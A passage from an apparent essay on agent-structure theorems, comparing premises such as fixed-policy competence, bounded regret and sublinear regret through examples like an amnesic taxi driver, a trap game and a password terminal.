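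Strong chess play doesn't prove that a system has this structure either. Endgame tables list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and a program that consults them can play those endings perfectly with almost no search. Fixed-policy competence at chess could imply search only if the program's length were also limited.

### An expert who forms no new memories

An illness could leave a taxi driver with thirty years of experience unable to form lasting memories. She would still remember her city as it was before the illness and could keep the last ten minutes in mind.

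As long as the city stays the same, she can satisfy the same fixed-policy premises as any other expert driver. An outsider who offered her enough choices between destinations could work out what she knows about the streets. She also seems to have all the structure an agent-structure theorem could establish, since she pictures the city, compares routes and wants to arrive.

Now a bridge closes, and she loses 20 minutes each time she heads for it, while a driver who can learn loses them only once. After 100 such trips, the amnesic driver has lost 2,000 minutes, and her average loss stays at 20 minutes per trip. She fails any premise that requires this average to shrink. She would do far worse in an unfamiliar city. A premise that requires learning over weeks would exclude her, though she is plainly an agent.

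The driver does learn over a short enough run, though. If she finds a street blocked and tries another, she will remember the obstruction for the rest of an eight-minute detour. Chollet's skill programs can also have a working memory and adapt to new situations within their task. Whether she has adaptive competence therefore depends on how long a run the premise covers and on what counts as part of the system, since the driver together with a notebook of closures could learn for years.

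Defenders of a learning requirement can reply that her competence comes from earlier learning and will decline as the city changes. If 2% of the streets change each year, about a third will have changed after twenty years. Testing her only in the first year would not show how she would cope with these changes, but a premise about unknown cities would.

How serious this is depends on the theorem's purpose. Kosoy studies agents because of the danger from AI systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to pursue goals nobody wanted. A system that stopped learning before deployment could still pursue such goals for as long as its model stayed accurate enough. A theorem that excludes the amnesic driver is therefore too narrow for Kosoy's purpose.

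### A world with one trap

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which learning from experience is fatal. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note and answering "No" loses it. But if the player answers "Yes" in round 13, the questioner shoots them. By then a sensible player has learned to answer "Yes" and dies, while a player who has learned nothing may answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter take intelligence to mean choosing the actions that one would expect to succeed, even if they sometimes fail.

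A player who knows about the gun can win 19 notes, the maximum, by following the rule "Yes, except in round 13". This player only needs to count rounds, and satisfies any fixed-policy premise for this game.

Now suppose the player doesn't know which of the twenty rounds is fatal, or whether any of them is. Being shot ends the player's winnings. Suppose also that the player never acts at random.

- If the player never says "Yes" before winning anything, and there is no gun, the loss is all 20 notes.
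- If the player first says "Yes" in round *k*, and that is the fatal round, the player wins nothing. An informed player would have won 19.

Every such player therefore loses at least 19 notes in some environment. Random choices don't help either if the game goes on forever. To have sublinear regret when there is no gun, a player must have some chance of saying "Yes" in some round. In the environment where that round is fatal, the player has the same chance of losing everything that comes later. So no player can satisfy the premise if there may be even one trap at an unknown time.

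Averaging over environments can fix this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether "Yes" or "No" wins the notes in a twenty-round game. In 1% of games, the winning answer is deadly in one round, which is equally likely to be any of the twenty. A player who tries one answer and switches if it doesn't pay loses about 0.6 of a note on average compared with an informed player. One who always says "Yes" loses about 10. So the learner, despite sometimes getting shot, satisfies a premise that permits an average loss of one note, while the player who can't learn does not.

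Such a theorem would need a justification for the weights it gives to environments. Altair suggests something like weighting environments by the length of their descriptions, and thinks a system should be able to reasonably anticipate the weights. Legg and Hutter's score uses a similar weighting, but Kosoy objects that it depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and that no useful theorem limits this dependence. Kosoy's argument about our one universe also applies, since a good average across environments does not help a player facing the gun.

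Another repair is to allow only traps that give a warning. If the questioner always put the gun on the table one round early, a player who understood the warning would survive. The class would then require the player to use evidence about danger without testing the danger itself.

Where danger comes without warning, fixed-policy competence may be the more natural premise. *General agents contain world models* suggests that the risk of death could force an animal to succeed without repeated attempts, and then the recovery theorem would apply to it. Its knowledge would have to come from evolution or from other animals. Requiring strong asymptotic optimality would instead select agents that, by the destruction theorem, almost surely destroy themselves unless they become unable to do so.

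### Guarantees without a deadline

Recoverable losses over a finite period don't affect whether regret is sublinear, so a theorem based on sublinear regret can't establish what the system's memory contains at any particular time.

The obvious reply is to require learning by a deadline. Kosoy wants a theory that covers how fast agents learn as well as what they can learn. For example, someone who expects an AI to learn human values needs to know whether it will have enough information in a practical amount of time.

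But deadlines can also make a premise impossible to satisfy, even where no mistake is permanent. In an example from Kosoy, an agent enters a password into a terminal one bit at a time. The correct password gives access to reward, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. A 20-bit password has 1,048,576 possibilities. An agent that tries them one after another can test about 50,000 in a million steps, so it has less than a 5% chance of getting in. An agent that already knows these 20 bits needs only 20 steps.

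If the terminal indicated whether each bit was right, the agent would make at most 20 mistakes. A premise that sets a deadline for learning therefore needs a class of environments in which useful evidence arrives early enough. The class must also be varied enough that no single fixed routine succeeds in every environment.

### Learning in the causal history

Garrabrant's version of the conjecture offers a compromise by allowing the agent-like architecture to be in the process that produced the system. Suppose engineers install controllers in many different chemical plants, and nearly all the controllers suit their plants. If the plants need different controllers, this can't be luck, so information about each plant must have reached its controller through the engineers, their tests or their training software. Reliable success therefore implies that something adapted, even if no controller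 ever learns.

A single controller can't support this conclusion, because it might suit its plant by chance. Even when a system has been adapted to its surroundings, the process that adapted it may not be agent-like. Natural selection fits bacteria to their surroundings through variation and survival, without a plan or a model of those surroundings. The causal history of a well-adapted system may therefore contain something that learned but no agent, which is less than Garrabrant's conjecture claims.

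Past learning explains why a system is competent, but it doesn't show what the system can do if its environment changes after the engineers have left.

### Four candidate premises

The table assumes that the environments in a class call for conflicting actions, so that no single routine works in all of them.

| Premise | What it excludes | What structure follows | Can a physical system satisfy it? |
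|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance in one known environment | Systems that do badly there, but not lookup tables, lucky guesses or built-in routines | No particular internal parts. An outsider who knows that the policy is optimal can gain information about the environment from it. | Yes |
| Good performance on many goals or domains, with an index | Specialists in one goal or domain, and learners that start out ignorant | Behavior reveals transition probabilities if the goals are deep enough, or a causal model if the announced changes are varied enough. Neither result requires a separate model or planner. | Yes, for goals of limited depth |
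| Bounded regret over a finite horizon, without an index | Systems that rely on knowing the environment beforehand, and learners that are too slow. Excluding large lookup tables also takes a length limit. | If the bound is tight enough, the memory state must come to differ between environments that need different actions. | Yes, if evidence arrives in time and the bound allows for exploration. With unforeseeable traps, the bound has to be an average over environments. |
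| Sublinear lifetime regret, without an index | Every system with finite memory if the evidence is noisy enough that any finite record can mislead, and every system if there are unforeseeable traps | Memory must eventually track the environment, but nothing follows about any particular time. | Not with such noisy evidence. It is possible in some classes where evidence is conclusive and mistakes are recoverable. |
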